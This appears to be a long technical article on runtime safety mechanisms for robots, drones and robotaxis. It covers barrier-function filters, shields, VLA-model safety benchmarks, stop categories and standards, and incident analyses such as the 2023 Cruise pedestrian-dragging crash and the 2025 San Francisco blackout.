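A machine that is safe now can already be unable to avoid an accident. If a robot approaches a staircase at 1 metre per second and its backup controller can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 0.5 metres to stop. At 0.4 metres from the edge, all its wheels are still on the floor, but the backup controller can no longer stop it in time.

The robot also keeps moving between checks, so it may pass one check at 0.55 metres and be at 0.45 by the next. The monitor therefore has to predict the state the planner's command would lead to, and switch if the backup controller could not recover from that state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a sound design requires this prediction, but they left it out because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. They saw no failure in their experiments.

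Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how far ahead a monitor has to predict. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path, as it would on a pavement. Before deployment, a program divides the robot's possible position and heading errors into small cells. For each cell, it calculates bounds on every path the robot could take under the backup controller. It keeps the cell only if all of those paths stay within the limit and return to the planned path. This takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for one backup controller. On the robot, the monitor only has to look up whether the predicted state lies in a kept cell.

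In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the calculation, looking one control cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit. The physical robot behaved differently when the researchers drove it around circular tracks and injected faults at random. The totals below combine three track curvatures and three backup controllers.

| Look-ahead | Interventions by the backup controller | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
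|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one cycle) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The calculation left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the real robot needed more room to recover than the equations predicted. A look-ahead of 0.75 seconds compensated for this on the test tracks, but Jäger and colleagues found that value by trial, and their proof does not cover the omitted effects.

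The further ahead the monitor looks, the earlier it hands over control. Even in the simulations with a one-cycle look-ahead, the backup controller took over when the robot was on average about 0.4 metres from its path, so the main controller could not use much of the metre of deviation it was allowed. Adding a second backup controller that could recover from other states raised the average to 0.44 metres.

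The researchers also tested a neural network that had learned to drive from human demonstrations. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from the path. The researchers counted about one intervention by the backup controller per run, excluding those at the start and end. They do not report how the network would have driven alone, so the runs show that the monitor interfered little, but not how many accidents it prevented. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13, out of a 50-millisecond cycle.

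### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has flown a backup controller of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. It oversees the pilot much as Simplex oversees a neural network, because pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn or fail to notice how close the ground is. The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path is about to touch the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

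Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. The manufacturer's figure doesn't include needless pull-ups or crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, it comes from years of ordinary flying, and no filter for AI-controlled robots has that kind of evidence.

The designers were unusually concerned that the system would be too cautious. They required it first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. Pilots would have switched off a system that pulled up too often during low-level flying, so this one waits until almost the last moment to act. This is reasonable only because it can predict the recovery accurately.

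Robots in homes and factories lack most of the conditions that make this possible:

| Condition | Fighter aircraft | Household or factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard | The ground stays still, and a map shows its height in advance | People, pets and trolleys move, and the robot has to detect them |
| The way out | Climbing leads away from the ground | No direction is always free |
| The machine's response | Flight tests have measured how the aircraft pulls up | Each new load or floor surface changes how the robot brakes |
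| After the recovery | A trained pilot takes over again | The planner that caused the problem may repeat it |

A robot that repeats one task inside a fenced factory cell is most like the aircraft, because its surroundings are known and engineers can measure its braking in advance.

### Control barrier functions

A backup controller replaces the planner's action entirely. A control barrier function lets a filter keep as much of the action as possible. The designer chooses a function *h* of the state *x* that is positive when the machine has room to spare, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is

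*C* = {*x* : *h*(*x*) ≥ 0}.

In its common linear form, the barrier condition limits how fast the remaining room may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The constant α determines how closely and how quickly the machine may approach the limit. If a proposed action violates the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it. A machine that starts inside the safe set stays there as long as the condition holds.

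Take a robot that drives straight towards a wall and must keep 0.3 metres away. At a distance *d*, the remaining room is *h* = *d* − 0.3, and it shrinks at the robot's speed *v*. With α equal to 1 per second, the condition becomes

*v* ≤ (1/s) × (*d* − 0.3 m).

At 0.8 metres from the wall, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. If the planner proposes 1.2 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 0.5; if the planner proposes 0.4, the filter leaves it unchanged. At 0.4 metres from the wall, the limit is 0.1 metres per second, so the robot slows as it approaches the margin and does not cross it.

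The filter depends on an accurate distance measurement. If the sensor reports 1.1 metres when the wall is 0.8 metres away, the limit rises to 0.8 metres per second, and the filter allows a speed that it should have reduced to 0.5. If the error persists, the robot keeps moving forward until the 0.3-metre margin is gone. The calculation raises no error because the values it uses all satisfy the condition.

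A larger α interferes less with the planner but requires harder braking. With α at 10 per second, the filter would allow the proposed 1.2 metres per second until the robot was 0.42 metres from the wall. The robot would then have to brake at 12 metres per second squared, which is more than the acceleration of free fall, and most wheeled robots would skid into the margin. With α at 1 per second, the filter would start to slow the same robot at 1.5 metres, and gentle braking at 1.2 metres per second squared would be enough. The simple condition above assumes that the motors reach the permitted speed at once, so the designer has to choose α to suit the robot's actual brakes.

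A filter that always makes the smallest change to the planner's command can bring the robot to a standstill. If a pillar stands directly in the robot's way, the filter responds to "drive forward" by slowing the robot until it stops in front of the pillar, while the planner keeps telling it to advance. This is called a deadlock, in which the robot stays safe but never finishes its task. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) attributes such deadlocks, as well as long detours, to most of these filters considering only the next action.

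Jäger and colleagues list two further problems. Small fluctuations near the limit can switch the filter on and off rapidly, which causes chattering much as in a Simplex system without a return threshold. The conditions can also conflict. If two people walk towards a robot from opposite sides, moving away from one brings it closer to the other, and there may be no action that satisfies both. The filter then has no action to return, so the system needs a separate response, usually a stop.

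### Shields

Barrier functions usually describe where a machine may be or how fast it may move. Many safety rules instead concern the order and timing of actions, such as "do not open the centrifuge until the rotor has stopped". A shield blocks any action that would break such a rule or make a later violation unavoidable.

To build a shield, engineers describe the situation as a finite set of states and list the moves between them. A program starts from the states that break the rule and works backwards, marking every state from which the machine can no longer avoid a violation. While the machine runs, the shield blocks each move that leads to a marked state and allows all the others.

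Suppose a laboratory robot has to turn off a heater within ten minutes of turning it on. After seven minutes, the planner proposes a trip to the storeroom, which takes four minutes there and back. The robot has not broken any rule yet, so a check of the current state would allow the trip. The shield blocks it because the robot would return a minute too late. It would have allowed the same trip if the planner had proposed it at five minutes.

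Shields suit planners that choose among named skills, because the number of states grows quickly with each added condition. Thirty yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion combinations, and the joint positions of a moving arm would add far more. A shield can also cause a deadlock if its rules conflict. A robot that must never leave a hot heater unattended and must leave the room when an alarm sounds has no permitted move if the alarm goes off while the heater cools. Engineers can find this conflict before deployment by searching for states without a permitted move, unlike the conflict that arises when two people approach.

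### Predictive filters

A predictive filter simulates what would happen after a proposed action and accepts the action only if a safe continuation exists. For the robot near the staircase, the filter could simulate driving on for a tenth of a second and then braking. If the robot would stop before the edge, the filter allows that tenth of a second of driving and then repeats the calculation.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks driving commands for mission failures as well as collisions. The monitor simulates a command over several future steps and rejects it if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up the remaining fuel budget. After a rejection, the car follows its lane at a lower speed.

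The tests used a simple highway simulator with a rule-based planner and deliberately faulty commands, and ran each method 108 times. The monitor raised the share of completed missions from 0.44 without any protection to 0.73, and cut the rate of restricted-zone violations from 0.31 to 0.15. A Simplex system that checked only driving safety also completed 0.44 of the missions and detected none of the mission faults, because a car can skip a checkpoint without coming near anything it could hit. The predictive monitor took 0.08 milliseconds per step.

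More than a quarter of the missions still failed. Slowing down and keeping to the lane keeps the car safe but may not get it to the checkpoint it was about to miss. The prediction also assumes that the car follows the same command throughout, so the monitor can reject a command that would have been harmless for one step if the car had braked afterwards. It can also accept a command that causes harm only after the last simulated step. A filter that requires each simulated path to end in a state the backup controller can hold avoids this second error, as long as its model of the machine is accurate.

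### AEGIS and the SafeLIBERO benchmark

To use a barrier function with a VLA model, a filter first has to find out where the obstacles are, because the model's output contains only movements. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present a filter called AEGIS that does this in five steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
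2. An object detector finds this object in the image.
3. Depth measurements turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper.
5. At every control step, the filter changes the proposed movement as little as possible to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The proof doesn't cover other objects or the rest of the arm, so the robot's elbow could still knock something over.

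They also created SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects past an obstacle. Each task has two obstacle settings. At Level I, the obstacle stands near the object the robot has to pick up, and at Level II, it stands in the path of the movement. Each setting has 50 variations, which makes 1,600 episodes in total. A collision does not end an episode, so the robot can knock over a bottle and still complete the task.

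Without AEGIS, the VLA model π₀.₅ avoided the obstacle in 17.1% of episodes and completed 57.8% of the tasks. With AEGIS, these figures rose to 68.9% and 67.5%. In a simpler setting where the gripper could move but not rotate, AEGIS raised avoidance from 18.7% to 77.9% and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. The filter calculation took 0.356 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card, under 2% of the control cycle.

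Avoiding collisions can help with the task, because a fallen bottle may block the object the robot needs, but it can also make the task harder. On the longest tasks, with rotation allowed, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with AEGIS. Hu and colleagues explain that the filter can push the arm into positions the model rarely saw in training, such as high above the table, and the model may not recover from them.

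They attribute most of the remaining collisions to vision errors. The system chose the wrong obstacle, located it inaccurately or discarded so many of its points that the ellipsoid was too small. In each case the filter kept the gripper away from the wrong region of space, much as the robot in the earlier example kept its distance from the wall's measured position when the wall was actually closer.

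The robot avoided collisions in 68.9% of episodes and succeeded in 67.5%, so the share in which it did both could be anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5%. Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm with two tasks and two obstacle levels. They report that π₀.₅ hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them, but they show these results in a video and don't give the number of trials.

### Correcting a movement while the model generates it

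AEGIS changes each action after the model has produced it, whereas English and colleagues correct a whole chunk of actions while the model is still producing it. Their method works with flow-matching models such as π₀.₅, which start with random numbers and refine them over about ten rounds into a chunk of ten actions.

After each round, the program adds up the proposed movements to predict where the gripper will be at each of the ten future steps. Between one step and the next, the remaining clearance *B* has to satisfy

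*B*ⱼ ≥ (1 − γ)*B*ⱼ₋₁.

This is the barrier condition for a machine that acts in separate steps. With γ = 0.9, the value used in the tests, each step may use up at most 90% of the remaining clearance. If a step breaks the condition, the program finds the smallest correction to the whole sequence and feeds the result into the next round. The model can then adapt the rest of the movement, for example by starting a gentle curve early instead of swerving at the last moment. Each correction takes less than a millisecond.

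In SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes and completed 81.62% of the tasks, compared with 18.69% and 50.88% for π₀.₅ without a filter. On the longest tasks, where a filter interferes repeatedly, success rose from 35.75% to 76.75%.

English and colleagues compare their method with AEGIS, but these figures don't show that it is better. Their program received the exact obstacle positions from the simulator, whereas AEGIS had to find the obstacle with cameras, and most of its failures arose at that step. The AEGIS figures come from the setting without rotation. The time limits must also have differed, which matters because a longer limit gives a robot more chances to finish. Hu and colleagues ended most tasks after 300 steps, while English and colleagues report an average of 484 steps for one of the same tasks.

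The method did worse in some cases. In one task with the obstacle near the target, it avoided collisions in only 46% of episodes, possibly because its simple shapes understated the clearance the objects needed. English and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

### Moving obstacles

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier filters for VLA models locate the obstacle only once, at the start, because the vision-language models that identify obstacles are too slow to run at every step. A filter designed this way fails when the obstacle moves.

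Their own filter, KNOWS, gets part of this information from the VLA model itself. The model has many attention heads, components that determine which parts of an image influence its output. Park and colleagues found one head that consistently focuses on the object the robot is about to approach. The filter treats that object as the target and all others as obstacles, while a fast tracker updates their positions. If the head does not clearly focus on one object, the filter treats them all as obstacles, so the robot can't reach its target until the signal becomes clearer. This is over-cautious but safe. If no safe action exists, the filter triggers an emergency stop.

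Park and colleagues added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves into the robot's way for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with π₀.₅ alone and with a filter that received the true obstacle position at the start and never updated it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the results were:

| Obstacle | Method | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed without a collision |
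|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target (Level I) | No filter | 88% | 12% |
| | Fixed position | 18% | 63% |
| | KNOWS | 24% | 60% |
| In the path (Level II) | No filter | 77% | 20% |
| | Fixed position | 24% | 56% |
| | KNOWS | 31% | 54% |
| Moving (Level III) | No filter | 76% | 21% |
| | Fixed position | 71% | 26% |
| | KNOWS | 27% | 56% |

The fixed filter did slightly better than KNOWS with still obstacles, helped by having their exact positions. With moving obstacles, the fixed filter was hardly better than no filter, while KNOWS performed about as well as before. Even so, KNOWS completed the task without a collision in only a little more than half of the episodes.

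Updating the positions takes up almost all the available time. The filter averages 49.3 milliseconds per step, and the control cycle lasts 50 milliseconds, so a step more than 0.7 milliseconds slower than average would miss the deadline. The measurement also used two professional graphics cards, one for the VLA model and one for the simulator and the filter. KNOWS protects only the gripper, and Park and colleagues call its barrier a practical safety margin rather than a formal proof. They tested it only in simulation.

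### Choosing a different route

*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters of this kind can veto an unsafe movement proposed by the planner but cannot propose a better one, such as grasping a bottle from the other side. Its system returns the choice of a better movement to the planner. A language model writes the robot's program and proposes a route, and a separate check rejects the route if the gripper or the object it holds would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it. The model then has to propose another route before the arm moves. A second routine chooses the side from which the gripper approaches the target.

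With GPT-6 Astra as the language model, the robot completed 81.2% of the SafeLIBERO tasks, avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of 320 episodes, and did both in 78.1%. A written instruction evidently could not replace a check outside the model. Without the two routines, the same agent did both in only 18.8% of episodes, although its prompt included an instruction not to touch the obstacle and it mentioned the obstacle in its written reasoning.

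This result can't be compared directly with those of the filters either. The agent had up to 900 steps per episode and used a different planner, and Xu and colleagues ran ten variations of each setting instead of 50. The wide clearance could also make the robot too cautious on a crowded shelf, because its route can't pass between two objects less than 24 centimetres apart.

Xu and colleagues tested a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 trials of each and two obstacles in every scene. Using GPT-5.5, the arm completed 26 of the 40 trials with the checks and 11 without them. It avoided the obstacles in 33 trials with the checks and 18 without them. This is a clear improvement, but the arm still hit an obstacle in 7 of the 40 trials with the checks.

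### Hazards that geometry does not express

A geometric filter doesn't check what the gripper is holding. A cup of cleaning fluid and a cup of water have the same ellipsoid, so AEGIS would guide either one around the milk carton and into a child's hands.

Some rules that depend on what objects are can still be written as geometric constraints. Park and colleagues cite a filter by Brunke and colleagues that applies barrier functions to semantic constraints. Such a filter can enforce "Do not carry water over a laptop" by treating the space above the laptop as an obstacle whenever the robot holds a cup of water. Another component must first recognise the laptop and the water.

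A safety filter that keeps a robot out of forbidden regions of space can't stop it from serving the wrong liquid. A shield could enforce the rule "do not hand over a cup until something has confirmed its contents", but a camera can't distinguish water from a clear cleaning fluid. The confirmation would have to come from elsewhere, such as a scanned label on the bottle and a record that the robot filled the cup from it. If someone had earlier refilled the bottle with something else, the shield would still allow the handover, and the filter's distance measurements, though correct, would not reveal the error.

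## Stopping a machine safely and restarting it

Filters, shields and predictive monitors usually stop the machine when they find no safe action. Stopping takes time and distance, and it may leave the machine in a worse position than before. The excavator kept swinging during its smooth stop, and a drone that switches off its motors falls. Designers therefore have to plan the stop like any other movement, and decide what must happen before the machine may move again.

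### Stop categories, monitored standstill and emergency stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the machine's power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies them to robot arms. The table adds two related functions, and the machines in the last column are examples.

| Function | What happens | A machine it suits |
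|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once | A light conveyor belt, which friction stops within centimetres |
| Category 1 | The motors brake the machine, then the power goes off | A mobile robot carrying a heavy pallet |
| Category 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep their power | A packing machine waiting for the next batch |
| Monitored standstill | The motors hold a position, and a separate circuit cuts the power if the position changes | An arm that waits while a worker takes a part from its gripper |
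| Emergency stop | A person presses a button that triggers a category 0 or 1 stop | A press with an operator beside it |

Schneider Electric describes Category 0 as an uncontrolled stop because nothing regulates the motion while the machine slows down, so it is not always the safest choice. The warehouse robot can brake from 1.2 metres per second in 0.45 metres. If it lost power and only friction slowed it, at 0.1 metres per second squared, it would roll 7.2 metres. Many robots therefore have spring-applied brakes, which clamp when the power fails, but a sudden clamp can tip a tall load.

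After a category 2 stop, the motors still have power, so a software error could set the machine moving again. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, this type of stop is only for changing the operating mode, not for responding to danger. Monitored standstill reduces the risk because a safety circuit, rather than the ordinary motor control, checks that the machine stays still. Universal Robots classes some of its category 2 stops as SS2, the drive standard's term for braking followed by such monitoring.

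A sensor triggers a protective stop, and a person triggers an emergency stop. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure", a backup to the main protection. Someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, and if that takes two seconds, the warehouse robot travels 2.4 metres before it starts to brake.

### The path of the stop signal

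A stop signal should bypass the planner, unlike a command to move. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes a robot controller in which a presence sensor connects to dedicated safety inputs, and a signal there triggers a category 0 or 1 stop. Engineers usually design the wiring so that the machine runs only while current flows. A cut cable or failed sensor then stops the machine, just as a person in the danger zone would.

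The planner must not be able to override the stop signal by repeating its command. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013) requires stop functions to take priority over start functions. Category 0 and 1 stops must also work in every operating mode, and category 0 takes precedence over the other categories.

Separate hardware keeps these functions working when the planner's computer freezes, runs out of memory or falls behind. Its program can be small enough for engineers to examine every state and measure the longest response time, and they can give it a reliability rating.

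A simple circuit also has very little information about its surroundings. It can detect that someone has crossed a line on the floor, but not whether the robot is blocking the only exit from a burning room. When a machine needs different stops in different situations, more complex software often chooses between them, and any error in its model of the surroundings can affect the stop.

### Humanoids and the draft standard for balancing robots

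When an ordinary factory arm loses power, its joint brakes hold it in place, but they don't secure the object in its gripper. A vacuum gripper can drop its load when the pump stops. A spring-closed gripper keeps its hold, but it may also trap someone's hand.

A balancing humanoid has no such resting posture while it stands. If a 60-kilogram robot collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a five-kilogram weight dropped from 9.6 metres. If an emergency-stop button cuts the power, the robot could therefore fall on and injure the person who pressed it. A category 1 stop is better if it gives the robot time to kneel or sit before the power goes off. However, the motors, balance sensors and software must then keep working for another second or two, and some of these may be the parts that have failed.

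Existing standards leave a gap here. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for service robots does not cover industrial settings.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. Titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, it was still a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could change. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by working group member Novanta, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which points to mid-2028. According to DIN, the German standards body, work on a European version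 began in January 2026.

Even the finished standard will leave out many humanoids. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not apply to robots in shops or homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a remote operator. A second part, on integrating the robots into particular workplaces, is still to be written. Until a standard for this type of robot is published, a manufacturer has to justify a humanoid's stop mainly through a risk assessment under general machine-safety rules.

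### Drones that switched off in the air

A drone can safely switch off its motors only after landing, so its software has to detect landings reliably. In December 2024, faulty readings from laser sensors made the software on two of Amazon's test drones register a landing while they were still in the air, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which draws on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The first drone cut the power to its propellers at 217 feet (66 metres), and the second did the same at 183 feet four minutes later. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes about 3.7 seconds and ends at about 130 kilometres per hour.

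The previous model had metal switches underneath that the ground pressed in on landing. UAS Vision's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Prior to Drone Crashes* reports that the older model's software confirmed a landing only when two of three sensors agreed. Under such a rule, one false reading can't stop the propellers, although two laser sensors with the same fault still could. The press reports blame rain and a software update that made the sensors more sensitive to it, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Whatever disturbed the sensors, a command that nobody can undo in the air should require more evidence than one that slows the drone.

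Landing early isn't always possible either. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test of a contingency landing in Oregon in February 2025. The testers placed a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the one under test. The flight ended in a collision that substantially damaged the drone but hurt nobody.

A parachute can help a drone without thrust only if it works. The map in the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report SUI-9903*, on a delivery drone crash, marks the parachute and the crash site in different places. Children from a forest playgroup and their teachers saw the crash from about 50 metres away and heard no warning signal.

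### The Cruise robotaxi on 2 October 2023

A car stays upright without power, but stopping in traffic can be dangerous because other vehicles keep moving. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, warned in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that unexpected braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision. Pulling over takes the car out of traffic but requires more movement and more information about its surroundings.

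At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was crossing Market Street in San Francisco. In the next lane, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 kilometres per hour) and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her.

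Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Cruise also commissioned a longer report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version omits parts of its analysis. NHTSA's summary of its own investigation quotes Cruise's description of the defect, so the technical account comes largely from the company. That account's findings about the car's behaviour after the impact are still unfavourable to Cruise.

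Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the commissioned report:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the woman, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
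| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on the type of object, the point of impact and the estimated severity. In this case, a frontal impact would have made the car do an emergency stop and stay where it was. A side impact led to a milder response, in which the car moved to the outermost lane and stopped.

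To locate the impact, the software used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. At that moment the laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, so the milder response need not have moved it. But the digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software treated the stopping place as unacceptable.

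Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software did what its designers had specified, but with a wrong estimate of where the woman was. It had also stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because after a collision it treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a person. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them.

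The second stop also depended on a wrong diagnosis. The woman's legs caused a mismatch in the wheels' rotations, which the software treated as a loss of driving capability. Without this stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Koopman notes that the report calls the stop "immediate", although it was designed to be gradual and took three seconds.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay still in the same situation. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Koopman argues for a broader rule that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath it.

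He also criticises the industry's term for the goal of the pullover, "minimal risk condition". The standard defines it only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not cover how the available stopping places compare or the risk of getting to them. The main danger to the woman under the car was the move to a supposedly safer place.

### Conditions for a restart

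The robotaxi stood still for a twentieth of a second, and no one had to approve its next movement. A latched stop prevents a machine from restarting this way because it stays in force until someone resets it, even after its trigger has gone. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains that the American machinery standard NFPA 79 requires a reset after a category 0 stop. The relays must not return to their previous state by themselves, so the machine doesn't start when the power comes back.

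Cruise already latched some faults. A car with a minor fault could finish its shift, and a car with a more serious one could drive back to the depot under stricter limits. At the three highest levels, the car had to stop and be collected by a field team. The first stop, after the car had hit a person, did not put it in one of these latched states, but the mismatch in its wheels' rotations later did.

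The person who clears a stop should be in a position to check that its cause has gone. The following division is an illustration, not a quotation from a standard:

| Cause of the stop | Who clears it | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner detected someone in a fenced area | The safety controller, if the scanner covers the whole area; otherwise a person outside the fence | The area is empty |
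| Someone pressed the emergency stop | A person at the machine | Why they pressed it, and whether anyone is within reach |
| The operator withdrew permission | Whoever may issue missions | The new mission |
| The machine hit something | A trained person who can see around and beneath it | The position of everyone nearby |
| A component failed | Maintenance staff | The repair and a test |

The planner can request a restart, but it should not be able to clear any of these stops. Otherwise a planted instruction or an error could undo the protection. Machine designers also separate the reset from the start command. Releasing the emergency-stop button allows a new start but doesn't cause one, so the person releasing it doesn't set the machine in motion while still standing beside it.

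After the reset, a machine can no longer safely follow its old plan. Suppose the warehouse robot has stood in an aisle for ten minutes. Someone may have put a pallet behind it, its load may have shifted, and its lease has probably expired. It needs a fresh observation of the aisle, a plan based on it and a renewed authorisation, as the excavator and the four-legged robot in NavGPT-3 did. A slow first movement gives a person nearby time to stop it again.

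The person who clears the stop also needs to know what others have seen. In the Cruise case, a remote operator had seen the woman on the car's hood and heard the bumps, but twenty minutes after the collision the company still classed it as minor. The first company-wide message saying that the car had moved with her underneath came at 3:45 am, more than six hours after the collision. A manager who relied on the company's classification might have cleared the car to drive on.

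People at the scene also need a way to keep the machine stopped. Eight minutes after the collision, emergency responders used the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed the woman. A hold control on the car would work even if no one answered the call, although passers-by could use it too.

### Remote supervisors and lost connections

A remote supervisor reacts too slowly to stop a machine in an emergency. Exponent's analysis for Cruise cites reaction times, for drivers already watching the road, of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for expected hazards and 2 to 3 seconds for unexpected ones at night. If a remote worker had connected five seconds after the impact and taken two more to react, the robotaxi would already have dragged the woman most of the distance. Remote staff can help decide whether to move the car only if it stays still until they have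 decided. Koopman considers a brief wait justified after a collision, even if the car blocks the road.

The connection can also fail, so each machine needs a response that works without it, such as stopping in an aisle, pulling over or landing. Commands that expire quickly, like those in AgenticJevNav, prevent a robot from following old orders, but an onboard system still has to choose how to stop.

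On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat dark signals as four-way stops but may ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many were affected at once that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the blackout knocked out cellular networks and emphasises the danger of robotaxis losing contact with remote staff.

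Such a backlog can grow quickly. In an invented example, 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes it contains 600 requests, and a car that joins it will wait 15 minutes. A supervisor who usually responds in seconds is then of no practical use, even though nothing is wrong with any single car.

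A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have to move them in a particular order. A system that handles each car's request separately can't plan that order. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and later announced an update to give them more information about regional power cuts.

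### False warnings and stopping by default

In security engineering, availability is a system's ability to do its job when people need it. A safe stop usually reduces availability, so an attacker who can trigger the stop can keep the machine idle, for example by placing a cardboard figure in front of a scanner or jamming a radio link. The San Francisco blackout was an accident, but false reports that prompt many vehicles to contact remote staff at the same time could produce a similar backlog.

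Digital signatures can protect a remote stop command from forgery, but they can't prevent someone from triggering a false stop by placing cardboard in front of a scanner. Requiring several sensors to agree before a stop would make this attack harder, but it would also delay or prevent some necessary stops. It is usually better to let one warning stop the machine and require more evidence before restarting it. The system can log the source of each stop and send a person after repeated warnings at the same spot. A machine could also slow down in response to a weak warning, which makes a false one less disruptive.

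The argument for stopping by default is strong when the machine is stable at rest and nothing is approaching it. A stationary warehouse robot can't run anyone over, and people have time to find out what is happening. In the Cruise case, the software selected pulling over as the appropriate response, and the car dragged the woman. Staying still would have prevented the dragging. A rule to stay still after a collision also requires less information than one that selects a manoeuvre based on the exact point of impact.

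The argument weakens when the surroundings keep moving. In an earlier recall notice, Cruise describes a robotaxi that stopped because its software predicted a frontal collision with a speeding car. The company defended the stop as the option with the least potential for a serious collision, but the software still had to rely on prediction to choose between two risks. A stop that is safe for one vehicle can also be harmful when many vehicles in a fleet do it, as the blackout showed.

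A sensible default therefore depends on both the machine and the trigger. After an unexplained impact, a car should stay still until someone has checked around and beneath it. After losing its connection on an open road, it should pull over if its own sensors show a clear path. A drone needs a landing place, and a humanoid needs a posture it can hold without power. Designers also have to test these responses in conditions that trigger many of them at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says that regulators who have seen a blackout handled badly should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Hundreds of stationary robotaxis could then block ambulances and fire engines, and their remote staff might have no connection to move them with.

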